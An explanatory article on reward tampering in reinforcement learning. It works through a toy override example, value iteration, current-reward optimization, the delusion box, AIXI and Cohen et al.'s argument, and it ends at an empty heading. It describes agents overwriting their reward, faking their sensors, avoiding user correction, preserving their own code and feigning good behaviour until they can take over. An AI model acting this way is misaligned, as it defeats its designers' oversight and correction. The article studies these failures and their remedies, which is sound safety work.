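# Would an agent tamper with its own reward? Answers under four idealizations of training

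## What is reward tampering, and which four idealizations of training are compared?

Reward tampering is a possible failure of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, a warehouse or a chat with a customer, and after each action it receives a number, the reward. Training makes the actions that led to high reward more frequent. An agent tampers with its reward when it interferes with whatever produces the number, so that the number stays high whether or not the task gets done.

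Theorists have argued since the late 2000s about whether a sufficiently capable agent would tamper with its reward. In most of their arguments, they assume an idealized end point of training, such as an agent with perfect knowledge of its world or unlimited time to think, and work out what that agent would do. They choose different end points, often without saying so, which makes it hard to tell whether two theorists disagree about how the same agent would behave or are describing different agents.

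### States, actions and policies

The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of environment states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action, and a reward function that assigns a number to each state (or to each pair of state and action). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) list some other assumptions in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*: time comes in steps, the agent freely selects its actions, and the transition probabilities stay the same. The modeller decides how much the state includes. The positions of dirt and obstacles may be enough for a robot vacuum cleaner, but for an agent acting in the wider world, the state might have to be the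 physical state of the entire universe.

A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every situation, including situations the agent will never meet. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected total reward in a fully specified environment.

"Total reward" needs some care if the agent runs forever, because the sum may then be infinite. The usual fix is a discount factor, written γ, a number between 0 and 1 by which each step of delay shrinks a reward. If the agent receives rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, the discounted total is

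r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away is multiplied by about 0.37. A constant reward of c on every step forever adds up to c/(1 − γ), which at γ = 0.99 is 100c. Everitt and colleagues instead add up undiscounted rewards over a finite episode. Either convention works for arguments about tampering, but discounting has the advantage of showing explicitly how much delay reduces a reward's value, and tampering usually takes some time to set up.

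### Observed reward and intended reward

The textbook MDP has a single reward function, and the agent receives exactly the reward that function assigns. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call this the secure feedback assumption in *REALab*. It holds in most simulators, where the score reaches the agent through a channel that no action inside the simulated world can affect. The assumption is much less safe outside simulators. A delivery robot's reward has to come from a camera, a program and perhaps a person with a rating form, all of which are in the same world as the robot.

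Without the assumption, we have to distinguish two rewards. The observed reward is the number that the agent or its training algorithm actually receives. The intended reward is the number the designer would want it to receive, given the real state of the task. The reward process, sometimes called the reward channel, connects the task to the observed reward. It consists of the sensors, the reward program, the human raters and the wiring between them. Kumar and colleagues model the gap between the two rewards with a corruption function, which takes the supervisor's true feedback and the current state of the world and returns the feedback the agent observes. The textbook case is the one where this function always returns the true feedback unchanged.

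They also built a simulated world, REALab, in which the gap is physical. Rewards are recorded as the distance between two blocks on the ground. If the agent pushes the block that marks the value, it falsifies its reward until the supervisor's next entry puts that block back in place. Pushing the base block does lasting damage, because the supervisor keeps measuring from where the base used to be.

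Reward tampering is inappropriately influencing the reward process so that observed reward no longer tracks intended reward. The qualifier "inappropriately" is needed because designers often want an agent to influence its own reward process, for instance by asking the user what she would like and getting a corrected reward function in return. For reward programs, Everitt and colleagues suppose that the user relies on certain conditions, under which the program will come to match her intentions. The agent tampers if it influences the program by making one of those conditions fail. This definition is workable but leaves the difficulty of specifying the conditions, and Kumar and colleagues concede that tampering is tricky to define precisely even where intuitions about particular cases are clear.

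An agent could tamper with its reward program, the program's input, or the people who give it feedback. Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code through a particular sequence of moves, and a capable agent could in principle use it to write its own score. As an example of corrupted input, Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a GPS bug which makes it appear to have arrived, and stops driving. Kumar and colleagues describe a personal assistant that gets its user addicted to games, since a user with simpler wants is easier to satisfy and gives better ratings.

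In reward gaming, by contrast, the agent collects high reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward function without changing the function. In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, and the agent learned to loop through three targets because this scored more than finishing the race. The score counter worked as written, and the flaw was in what the designers had chosen to count. Gaming and tampering need different remedies. Securing the score counter would not have fixed the boat race, and a perfectly chosen reward function does not protect against an agent that can overwrite it. The literature uses the terms inconsistently. "Reward hacking" often covers both, and Everitt and colleagues describe the corruption of a reward program's inputs as one variety of gaming. It is more useful to distinguish agents that change the reward process from agents that exploit it as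 it stands.

Everitt and colleagues point out that nobody can tell from a standard MDP alone whether a policy tampers. The MDP contains states, actions and numbers, so someone outside it has to judge which part of the environment is the reward program and which ways of influencing it break the conditions the user relied on. An agent that maximizes observed reward treats a high reward obtained by tampering like any other high reward.

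### The rat and the lever

The best-known case of a learner that sets its own reward is a laboratory rat. *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (Olds and Milner, 1954) describes rats that could press a lever to send current through electrodes in their brains. Each rat had three hours with a working lever and then half an hour with a dead one, and the experimenters compared how much of the time it spent pressing, according to *Olds & Milner, 1954*, a summary on the neuroscience blog NeuWrite West. At some electrode sites, the rats pressed far more when the lever worked. At others they avoided the lever, and at many the current made no difference.

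In recollections quoted by Thompson (1999) in *James Olds*, Olds said that the first rat in the lever box stimulated itself about once every five seconds. He also recalled putting a hungry rat in a T-shaped maze with food at the end of both arms and a shock to the brain halfway down the right one. The rat went to the halfway point and never continued to the food. In a later review, Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, described a rat that pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then started again at the same rate. Well-fed rats also crossed a grid to reach the next lever despite painful shocks to their feet, and they put up with far more pain than rats that had gone a day without eating and were running for food.

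In science fiction, most famously Larry Niven's stories, the human version of this rat is called a "wirehead", and AI researchers borrowed the word. Some of them use "wireheading" for every kind of tampering, but the term is more useful when reserved for tampering in which the agent sets its own reward signal directly. The car with the GPS bug tampers without wireheading, because its reward program still calculates the reward, but from a false position.

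The experiments support a more limited comparison with artificial agents than their fame suggests. Everitt and colleagues repeat the common account that the rats forgot to eat and sleep. The preference for stimulation over food and water is well attested, including in the review *Dopamine and Beyond*, but the rat in the 26-hour session did sleep. The behavior also depended on where the electrode was. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus kept pressing until they were exhausted, while those with electrodes further forward in the brain slowed down considerably when they could press around the clock.

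How the rats discovered the lever matters more for the question of tampering. The experimenters had done the wiring, and in Olds's apparatus the pedal lay where a rat would step on it when looking out of the only opening. Even rats that received no current pressed it about 25 times in the first hour, so every rat ran into its "override" early, repeatedly and by accident. The results are good evidence, but only about learners that have already felt the current.

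The evidence is also mixed on whether the rats were pursuing the stimulation or just repeating whatever had last been rewarded. When the experimenter cut the current, the first rat pressed about seven more times and went to sleep, then began again after a free shock, which looks like repetition. But rats that ran a maze for stimulation were heading for something they remembered. Their first run of the day, before they had received any current, took over 100 seconds on the first day, then about 50, 30 and 12 on the next three.

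### The terminal example

A small artificial example lets us apply several theories to the same numbers. An agent starts at a workstation, where doing its job gives a reward of 0.8 per step. It can also walk down a corridor to a terminal and press an override, which gives it a reward of 1 per step until it leaves the terminal and the override lapses. The discount factor is 0.99 unless stated otherwise.

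| Where the agent is | Action | Where this leads | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workstation | Work | Workstation | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Workstation | Leave | Corridor | 0 | 0 |
| Corridor | Walk on | Terminal, override off | 0 | 0 |
| Corridor | Go back | Workstation | 0 | 0 |
| Terminal, override off | Press override | Terminal, override on | 0 | 0 |
| Terminal, override off | Go back | Workstation | 0 | 0 |
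| Terminal, override on | Stay | Terminal, override on | 1 | 0 |
| Terminal, override on | Go back | Workstation | 0 | 0 |

The two reward columns differ in only one row. Without the last column, the terminal is just a higher-reward option that takes three steps to reach. This illustrates the earlier point about standard MDPs, that only the intended reward marks the override as tampering. The override is wireheading in the narrow sense, since pressing the button sets the reward signal directly.

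The tampering states are those in which the agent tampers or benefits from having tampered. They are the two terminal rows of the state list, one with the override off and one with it on. The corridor is not a tampering state because an agent there has done nothing to its reward process, although it has stopped working, which is a loss for its employer.

Honest work gets a reward of 0.8, which leaves room for the override to give more. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent has nothing to gain from tampering with a reward function that already gives the maximum in every state. Most of the other choices make tampering easy. The override always works, pressing it takes no skill, nobody notices, and nobody switches the agent off. A real reward process would have locks and supervisors, which matter in practice, but including them would make it harder to compare what each idealization's agent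 does when it has the opportunity to tamper.

With four states and two actions in each, there are sixteen policies that always pick the same action in a given state. Eight of them pick "work" at the workstation. An agent that starts there and follows any of these eight will work on every step forever and never reach the states where the eight differ, so an observer watching it can't tell which one it is following.

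### Four agents at the workstation

The first idealization is the optimal policy of a known environment. The agent already knows the whole table, or at least the observed column, so it has nothing left to learn. It also has unlimited time to calculate. The policy is optimal from every state, including states the agent would never choose to enter.

The second idealization replaces the table with a set of beliefs. A Bayes-optimal policy has the highest expected total reward, averaged over the agent's beliefs about which environment it is in and taking into account what it could still learn. An agent that has only ever worked at the workstation might hold two hypotheses that both fit everything it has seen: its reward comes from finished work, or it comes from whatever number the terminal sends out. Everitt and colleagues model this uncertainty by adding hidden parameters to the MDP, each with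 a probability distribution. They let the agent's choices depend on its whole history, since past rewards are evidence about the hidden parameters. The most famous agent of this type is AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of a general learner. An agent can also have beliefs about which reward the designer intended, and one built to maximize that unknown reward differs from one that maximizes whatever number it receives.

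The third idealization includes an actual training process. A learning algorithm adjusts a policy, perhaps for unlimited time and with perfect results, but only in the states that training visits, which never include the tampering states. The door to the terminal may have been locked during training, or the agent may never have wandered that far. The policy still determines what the agent does if the door later opens, because a policy specifies an action for every situation.

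The fourth idealization drops the assumption of unlimited capacity. A capacity-limited policy is a learned policy with too few adjustable parameters to treat every situation separately, so it must generalize. In the terminal example, a lookup table with four entries could treat every state separately, so a policy is capacity-limited there only if it has fewer than four adjustable parameters. Realistic environments have so many situations that every learned policy is capacity-limited. Training that changes such a policy's behaviour at the workstation also shifts its behaviour in the corridor and at the terminal, even if training never visited those places.

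| Idealization | What has no limit | What the agent knows | States over which it maximizes reward | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy of a known environment | Computation | All transitions and all rewards | Every state | Only ties between equally good actions |
| Bayes-optimal policy | Computation, including the weighing of every hypothesis | Its prior beliefs and its history so far | Every history its beliefs allow, averaged over the possible environments | The prior beliefs, which someone has to choose, and ties |
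| Policy trained without visiting tampering states | Training time and capacity, within the visited states | What training showed it; nothing about reward in the tampering states | The visited states only | What it does in the tampering states |
| Capacity-limited policy | At most training time and data | Whatever regularities fit into its parameters | The visited states, on average and as far as its parameters allow | Which of several well-scoring general rules it has learned, and so its behaviour elsewhere |

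The first two rows describe a policy by what it achieves and contain no learning algorithm, so someone who knows the environment, or the prior, can derive the agent's behavior by hand. In the other two, the behavior depends not only on the reward function but also on which situations the agent encountered in training and how the learning algorithm generalizes from them to new ones.

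## Would the optimal policy of a known environment tamper?

In the terminal example, the optimal policy tampers if the discount factor γ is high enough. An agent that works forever receives 0.8 on every step, for a discounted total of 0.8/(1 − γ). An agent that goes straight for the override receives nothing for the three steps it takes to leave the workstation, walk down the corridor and press the button, and then 1 on every step after that. Its discounted total is γ³/(1 − γ), because the rewards start three steps late. The optimal policy therefore tampers when γ³ exceeds 0.8, which happens when γ is above about 0.928.

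At γ = 0.99, tampering is worth 97.0 and working 80, so the agent tampers. At γ = 0.9, tampering is worth 7.29 and working 8, so the agent stays at its workstation. A compromise, such as working for a while and then leaving, always has a value between the two. Without discounting, in an episode of N steps, working is worth 0.8N and tampering N − 3. Both are worth 12 when N is 15, and in any longer episode the agent tampers.

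The agent with γ = 0.9 is less trustworthy than its behavior at the workstation suggests. From the corridor, the override is two steps away and turning back also takes a step, so an optimal agent there continues toward the override whenever γ is above 0.8. At the terminal, it presses the button at any γ above zero. If someone carried the γ = 0.9 agent into the corridor, it would tamper. Its policy includes a complete plan for tampering, which it doesn't use when it starts at the workstation.

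### How value iteration finds the override

Comparing two plans by hand works only in a very small environment. Value iteration is a standard procedure that finds the optimal policy without anyone having to list the plans. It gives each state s a value V(s), the highest total discounted reward the agent can expect from there on. The correct values satisfy

V(s) = the maximum, over actions a, of r(s, a) + γV(s′)

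where r(s, a) is the reward for the action and s′ is the state it leads to. (If chance affects the next state, V(s′) becomes an average over the possibilities.) The procedure starts with a value of zero for every state, works out the right-hand side for each state from the old values, puts the results in their place, and repeats. After k sweeps, V(s) is the most the agent can collect in k steps. At γ = 0.99 the terminal example goes as follows, with the best action beside each value.

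| Sweep | Workstation | Corridor | Terminal, override off | Terminal, override on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80, work | 0, either | 0, either | 1.00, stay |
| 2 | 1.59, work | 0.79, go back | 0.99, press override | 1.99, stay |
| 7 | 5.43, work | 4.80, walk on | 5.79, press override | 6.79, stay |
| 16 | 11.88, leave | 12.86, walk on | 13.85, press override | 14.85, stay |
| Limit | 97.03, leave | 98.01, walk on | 99.00, press override | 100.00, stay |

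In the first sweep, the override raises the value only of the state in which it is already on. In the second, pressing the button has a higher value than going back because it leads to a state with value 1. The best action changes at sweep 7 in the corridor and at sweep 16 at the workstation, where the value of leaving then exceeds that of working by less than a thousandth of a point. This is consistent with the undiscounted result, in which 16 steps is the shortest episode where tampering yields more reward than working. Each further sweep multiplies the remaining error by at most γ, so the values converge.

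Value iteration does not depend on the agent's experience. It takes the reward at the terminal directly from the table and passes it back along the transitions that lead there. Olds's rats, by contrast, had to step on the pedal before the current could affect their behavior. Because the maximum covers every action in every state, the agent cannot overlook or ignore the override just because it has never tried it. The agent would keep working at its task instead of using the override if a row of the table were missing, or if it could look only 15 steps ahead, but this idealization rules out both ignorance and limits on computation. Algorithms that learn by trial and error reach the same values only if they try every action in every state often enough, which is a condition on training, not on the reward.

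### When an optimal policy leaves the override alone

Suppose that honest work yields a reward of w per step, the override yields 1, and tampering takes d steps to set up. The optimal policy then tampers if γ^d > w. At γ = 0.99 and w = 0.8, it tampers if the setup takes 22 steps or fewer.

If d is zero, impatience does not prevent tampering. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove this for a more general setting. They assume that the agent can tamper in every state, that tampering immediately yields the maximum reward of 1, and that honest actions yield at most some amount below 1. The optimal policy then tampers at every discount factor, including zero. Their main case is a language model that grades its own answers and receives the grade as its reward. Such a model can tamper immediately by giving a bad answer a perfect grade.

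The same inequality shows what would keep the agent working. If honest work already yields the maximum reward, tampering adds nothing. In the terminal example at γ = 0.99, even a reward of 0.98 per step for honest work would be enough, because the delay reduces the override's value by about 3%. If no sequence of actions leads to the override, its reward doesn't affect the value of the workstation, however large it is. A short horizon also works, but an agent too impatient to walk to the terminal is also too impatient for honest projects that take equally long to start yielding the same reward per step.

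Finally, tampering might lose the agent more reward than it gains. At γ = 0.99, the agent would stay at its workstation if pressing the button carried a one-off penalty of more than 17.4, the reward from nearly 22 steps of work. It would also stay if, once the override was on, there were more than about a 0.2% chance per step that someone would switch it off for good.

The penalty needed to prevent tampering depends on how much the agent gains by it, and the gain can be tiny. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, studied agents that fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agent is rewarded for reaching the goal and for reducing "needs" that grow over time. An extra action resets all its needs to zero. Since the agent can't reduce a need below zero, repeated resets soon earn almost nothing. Value iteration on a small grid gave a policy that used the reset once or twice and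 still reached the goal. Tampering added only 0.012 or 0.048 to the total reward, depending on how fast the needs grew, and a penalty of more than 0.0114 or 0.035 per reset, respectively, stopped it. Agents that Metoyer trained on larger versions of the task mostly failed it when they had the reset action, so the optimal policy was a poor predictor of their behavior.

That case also shows that tampering is distinct from neglecting the task. In the terminal example, the agent does both because the override gives reward only while the agent stands beside it. If the button gave reward once and then did nothing, an optimal agent might press it and return to the task.

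A supervisor's penalty deters an optimal agent from tampering only if the agent has no profitable way around the supervisor. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that a capable agent that expected humans to shut it down for tampering would wait until it had a workable plan to take over. Until then it might behave well to avoid suspicion. The scenario is speculative, but the logic follows from the idealization. If the table has a row for disabling the supervisor, value iteration will evaluate that action along with the rest.

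### Reward functions that the agent can change

In the terminal example, the override is part of the state. Everitt and colleagues separate the settings of the reward program, Θ, from the state, S, in what they call an MDP with a modifiable reward function. The observed reward at step t is R(Sₜ; Θₜ), and the intended reward is R(Sₜ; Θ\*), where Θ\* denotes the settings that match what the designer wants. The next settings depend on the current settings, Θ\*, the state and the agent's action, so the user can correct them and the agent can interfere with them. In the terminal example, Θ would record whether the override is on.

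They draw the model as a causal influence diagram. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses this type of graph to work out what an agent has reason to observe or control. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means one thing can causally affect another. Two kinds of route lead from the agent's action A₁ to the next reward, R₂. On the route A₁ → S₂ → R₂, the agent earns reward by changing the state of the world, as the designer hoped. The route A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂ runs through the reward program and indicates a possible incentive to tamper.

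*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines an instrumental control incentive as an agent's ability to influence its utility through some variable. This requires a directed path from the decision to the utility that passes through the variable. If no such path exists, the agent has no reason to influence the variable, whatever the numerical values are. If a path exists, whether the agent uses it depends on those values. At γ = 0.9, for example, the agent at the workstation has a path to the override but does not take it. For this reason, Everitt and colleagues claim only that a standard reinforcement learning agent *may* have an instrumental goal to tamper with its reward function.

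Their running example is a gridworld, a board of squares on which the agent moves around and can push rocks and diamonds. The user wants diamonds in a goal area and no rocks. One setting fixes the reward for each diamond in the area, and another fixes the reward for each rock. Each setting is either +1 or −1, and the agent can flip it by stepping on its tile. The program starts out rewarding rocks instead of diamonds by mistake, but if the agent steps on the user's tile, the user corrects both settings. The designer relies on the agent not to avoid the user or step on the settings tiles.

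A standard optimal agent tampers with its reward by setting both rewards to +1, and then collects both rocks and diamonds. A designer who checked only for diamonds in the goal area might think that nothing was wrong.

### Optimizing the current reward function

An obvious remedy is to lock the reward program away. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, expect a sufficiently capable agent to find a way around most locks, and would rather remove its reason to look for one. Their method, current-reward-function optimization, goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of its own code. At step k, a standard agent chooses the policy with the highest expected value of

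R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ₊₁) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ₊₂) + …

An agent that optimizes its current reward function chooses the one with the highest expected value of

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ) + …

The agent simulates the futures its policies might lead to and scores them all with the current reward function. Later settings of that function therefore don't affect the scores. The current settings do, but the agent can't influence them because they precede its action. To score futures this way, the agent must be able to find out what reward the current function would give in an imagined state, which ordinary agents cannot do.

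In the terminal example with the override off, the present function gives a reward of 0.8 for work and 0 for standing at the terminal. Working scores 80 and staying at the terminal scores 0, and working also scores higher at every other discount factor. If the override were already on, the present function would be the override's, and staying at the terminal would be optimal. The method gives an agent no reason to corrupt a good reward function, but it doesn't correct a function that is already bad.

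Everitt and colleagues tested the idea on a version of rocks and diamonds in which the agent changes the rules by pushing words around the board. A standard learner soon discovered that it could get more reward by changing the rules. The current-reward agent received less observed reward but was much better at collecting diamonds. It had learned separate estimates of how many rocks and how many diamonds its actions would bring to the goal area, and it chose which estimate to use based on the current rules.

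The agent still compares policies as thoroughly as before and picks the best, but by a different measure, so Everitt and colleagues describe the method as a change to the utility function. Reward gaming remains possible. An agent that optimized its current reward function in CoastRunners would still loop through the three targets, because that function rewards looping.

### Does the agent foresee its own change of objective?

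An agent that always follows its present reward function gets a new objective whenever that function changes. It might push rocks into the goal area and then, after its reward function is corrected, clear them out to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues call this time-inconsistency, or TI, and describe two ways of handling it. A TI-considering agent takes into account that its later decisions may serve a different reward function. A TI-ignoring agent plans as if all its later decisions would serve the present one.

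The two agents value the trip to the terminal differently. At γ = 0.99, a TI-considering agent predicts that it will stay there once the override is on, so the trip is worth 0 by its present reward function. A TI-ignoring agent evaluates the trip as if it would press the button and then return to the workstation, which takes a single step. The round trip includes four steps without reward (leave, walk on, press, go back), so it is worth 0.99⁴ × 80, or about 76.8, compared with 80 without the trip, and neither agent goes. But if pressing the button also brought a bonus with a present value of more than about 3.2, enough to make up the difference, the TI-ignoring agent would press it, acquire the new objective and never come back.

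In rocks and diamonds, the same lack of foresight is useful. Both agents start with a reward function that mistakenly favors rocks. The TI-considering agent predicts that visiting the user would make it stop favoring rocks, so it avoids the user, leaves the settings alone and gathers rocks. The TI-ignoring agent also heads for the rocks, but it doesn't account for this change, so it takes the direct route and meets the user. The user corrects the settings, and the agent then gathers diamonds as intended.

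Which variant is safer depends on whether the designer worries more about accidents or about having got the reward function wrong. Older work focused on accidental or self-serving changes. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves that an agent will not modify its utility function if it requires every modification to be a strict improvement according to its current one. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) wanted a guarantee that covers every optimal policy, since an agent that has a safe optimal policy might still follow a different one. They give the example of a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface and replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. They conclude that the possibility of self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the consequences and judges them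 by its current utility function.

By that standard, the TI-ignoring agent is the unsafe one, although it is the one that ends up gathering diamonds. Under the 2016 result, the agent protects whatever objective it starts with, which is good if the objective is right. A designer who expects to make corrections has more to fear from an agent that resists them. Other designs address this resistance by treating the user's corrections as evidence about the intended reward, or by having the agent optimize the reward function it would have had under some harmless policy.

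These results depend on assumptions that Everitt and colleagues express as missing arrows in their diagrams. First, the reward function must be private, meaning that its settings do not directly affect the rest of the world. If other parties could inspect the function, an agent might change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. Second, the reward must depend on the state and not on the settings themselves. Otherwise, the agent could prefer a particular future reward function for its own sake. The result for TI-considering agents also requires that the settings carry no information about what will happen next. Without this third assumption, such an agent might alter its reward function just to learn something from the user's reaction. Under all three assumptions, the only instrumental goal a TI-considering agent may have for its reward function is to preserve it. A TI-ignoring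 agent has no instrumental goal to influence its reward function as long as the first two assumptions hold.

The assumptions don't cover the information that reaches the reward program. In another version of the gridworld, the agent and the reward program receive observations of only four squares at a time, and the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its own camera lens. It gets the most reward by filling its view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area. The reward function stays the same, so a rule against valuing changes to it does not help. Everitt and colleagues suggest basing reward on the agent's beliefs about the world, because an agent that remembers taping up the pictures still benefits from knowing where the real diamonds are.

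### From the formula to a learning algorithm

Current-reward optimization is easy to write down for an agent that can simulate the future and query its reward function, but most learning algorithms do neither. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) adapts the idea to algorithms that store their experiences and learn action values from them. When an experience brings a surprising reward, the program trains one copy of the agent with that experience and one without it, then scores both resulting policies using the agent's current estimates of reward and value. If learning from the experience would lower the score, the program discards it.

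The protected learner was tested in seven environments. In one, rocks and diamonds, a switch changes the observed reward for rocks from −1 to +10, while the reward for diamonds stays at +1. The ordinary learner exploited the switch. In all seven environments, the protected learner did about as well as an agent trained on the true reward.

The protection depends on the agent first getting experience free of tampering. In the gridworlds, this came from copies of the environment with no opportunity to tamper. Without it, the agent did no better than the ordinary learner. Unlike the optimal policy of a known environment, the agent has to learn what its current reward function is, and a bad first estimate can perpetuate itself.

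Opryshko and colleagues also tried dropping the check and freezing the reward estimate after the initial training, which is close to the simplest form of current-reward optimization. In five of the seven environments, the agent matched the one trained on the true reward. It could no longer change the function it was maximizing, but where the frozen estimate contained errors, it exploited them and failed. In one run with a simulated walking robot, the return the agent predicted rose far above what it could achieve, while its actual performance collapsed.

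## Would a Bayes-optimal agent that maximizes observed reward tamper?

A Bayes-optimal agent tampers if it is confident enough that tampering would work to risk the loss from a failed attempt. Unlike an agent that knows the whole table, it must decide whether finding out if tampering works is worth the risk. If it decides against trying, it may do its job forever and never learn that the override would have yielded more reward.

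In principle, value iteration still solves the problem, provided the agent's beliefs count as part of the state. Every observation then moves the agent from one state of belief to another. The value of an experiment, like that of any other action, is the total reward the agent expects afterwards, averaged over the possible results. A Bayes-optimal agent therefore explores only when it expects the information to raise its total reward.

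### AIXI

AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, takes as its hypotheses all the computer programs that could be producing its observations and rewards. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes its rule for choosing action k, in a life of m steps, on one line:

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The rule is easiest to read from the right. The last sum runs over every program q that, given the actions a₁ to aₘ, would output exactly the observations and rewards o₁r₁ to oₘrₘ. Each program has weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is its length in bits, so a program 10 bits longer than another starts with 1/1,024 of its weight. AIXI learns only by dropping programs whose output disagrees with what has happened. The bracketed term is the total reward still to come. To its left, maxima alternate with sums because the agent acts, sees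 what happens and acts again. The agent averages over what it might perceive and assumes that it will choose the best action at every later step.

No program can compute AIXI's choices exactly, but a scaled-down approximation has learned tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and Pacman without knowing the rules in advance. Theorists use AIXI as a limiting case. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) still treats the theory built around it as the endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence.

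The rewards in the formula are observed rewards, and the intended reward appears nowhere in it.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) gave an AIXI-like agent a "delusion box", a device that sits between the world and the agent's inputs. With each action, the agent also sends the box a short program, which transforms the world's output before the agent perceives it. At first the box passes everything through unchanged. An agent that maximizes reward can program the box to replace the reward with 1, the maximum, and leave its other observations alone.

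Let P be the agent's belief that the box exists and r the average reward it expects without using it. Ring and Orseau bound the average reward per step from each choice:

using the box: more than P × 1

not using it: less than P × r + (1 − P) × 1

Both bounds lean toward honesty. In worlds without a box, the attempt to use one counts for nothing, and honest behavior counts as if it earned a perfect 1. The agent must prefer the box once P exceeds 1 − P(1 − r), which rearranges to

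P > 1/(2 − r)

The threshold is 0.667 for r = 0.5, 0.833 for r = 0.8, and 0.980 for r = 0.98. The agent will certainly use the box by the time its belief reaches the threshold. It may start at a much lower belief, because an honest agent in a world without a box would rarely get perfect reward, and a failed attempt may lose very little reward.

Ring and Orseau address how the agent came to believe in the box only in a footnote, where they assume that it has already explored its environment and that P is as high as the argument needs. *Model-based Utility Functions* restates the proof and adds that exploring can push P arbitrarily close to 1. This is true of an agent that explores, but the proof does not address whether a reward maximizer would explore. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) avoids that question by proving that a Bayes-optimal agent will rewire its reward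 if rewiring guarantees more than any honest course of action could earn. The guarantee leaves the agent nothing to find out, so the case is close to that of a known environment.

Ring and Orseau also considered three other agents with access to the box. The first seeks a goal that it recognizes from its observations, and the second seeks to predict its observations correctly. Both use the box, the first to show itself the goal and the second to feed itself a sequence that is easy to predict. This blinds them to their surroundings, while the reward maximizer can still see because it falsifies only its reward. The third agent seeks knowledge and has no lasting use for the box, because it can learn nothing from inputs it has written itself.

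*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends the theory of AIXI from rewards to a wide class of utility functions, partly because a reward-maximizing AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards they chose. These functions assign a value to the agent's history of actions and perceptions. This gives a designer more freedom, but as the goal-seeker's failure shows, a utility function that depends only on perceptions is still open to the delusion box.

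### From tampering to survival

Hutter doubted that AIXI would tamper. In a 2012 list of open questions, he asks whether it would "take drugs", meaning hack its reward system, and answers "likely no", since long-term reward would be small if the agent died of it. He cites Ring and Orseau as a caution. His reason applies to an agent that tampering would incapacitate, but the agent with the delusion box still sees the world clearly and can look after itself.

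In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment read and overwrite the agent's code. In their simplest case, the environment can replace the agent only with a "simpleton" program that always takes the same action and sets the box to output 0. The original program sets the box to output 1 for as long as it runs. The agent therefore gets a reward of 1 on each step its code is intact and 0 otherwise, so its total reward is the number of steps it survives. An optimal reward maximizer in this case behaves exactly like an agent whose only purpose is to preserve its code.

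They show this for agents that know their environment, and say it is reasonable to expect a learning agent to end up doing the same. They present their results as "statements" with "arguments", not as theorems. The equivalence applies only once tampering has become the agent's whole source of reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* adds that an agent that expects to tamper later has a reason to avoid being switched off even before it tampers.

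### Does reward follow the world or the signal?

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) try to supply the step that Ring and Orseau assumed. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, they argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would itself investigate whether it could control its reward. Cohen, a machine learning researcher at Oxford, explains their thought experiment in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1, which assumes away the problem of measuring what people want. A camera points at the display, a program reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward.

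The agent can explain its rewards in at least two ways. Its reward could be the number the box displays or the number the camera picks up. The two hypotheses predict different rewards only when something comes between the display and the camera, such as a sheet of paper with a 1 written on it.

Bayes' rule gives the agent's odds between them after it has seen some data:

P(signal | data) / P(world | data) = [P(signal) / P(world)] × [P(data | signal) / P(data | world)]

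While the agent leaves the camera alone, both hypotheses predict the same data with the same probability. The last fraction is therefore exactly 1, and the odds stay at their prior value however long the agent works. Other evidence can change which hypotheses remain plausible. For example, the agent may see someone else cover the camera, or it may read its own wiring diagram and discard programs that contradict it. But if two programs agree about everything the agent has observed, their relative odds still depend only on the prior.

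The paper's abstract goes further, claiming the agent may conclude that its designers were satisfied by the sending of the reward itself, and that "no observation can refute that". This is because observed reward is by definition the number that arrives. If the sheet of paper fools the camera, the test confirms that reward follows the signal. If it doesn't, perhaps because a second camera checks the first, the agent learns that it interfered in the wrong place. Reward could still follow the signal at some later point, such as the memory cell where the number is stored.

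### What a test costs

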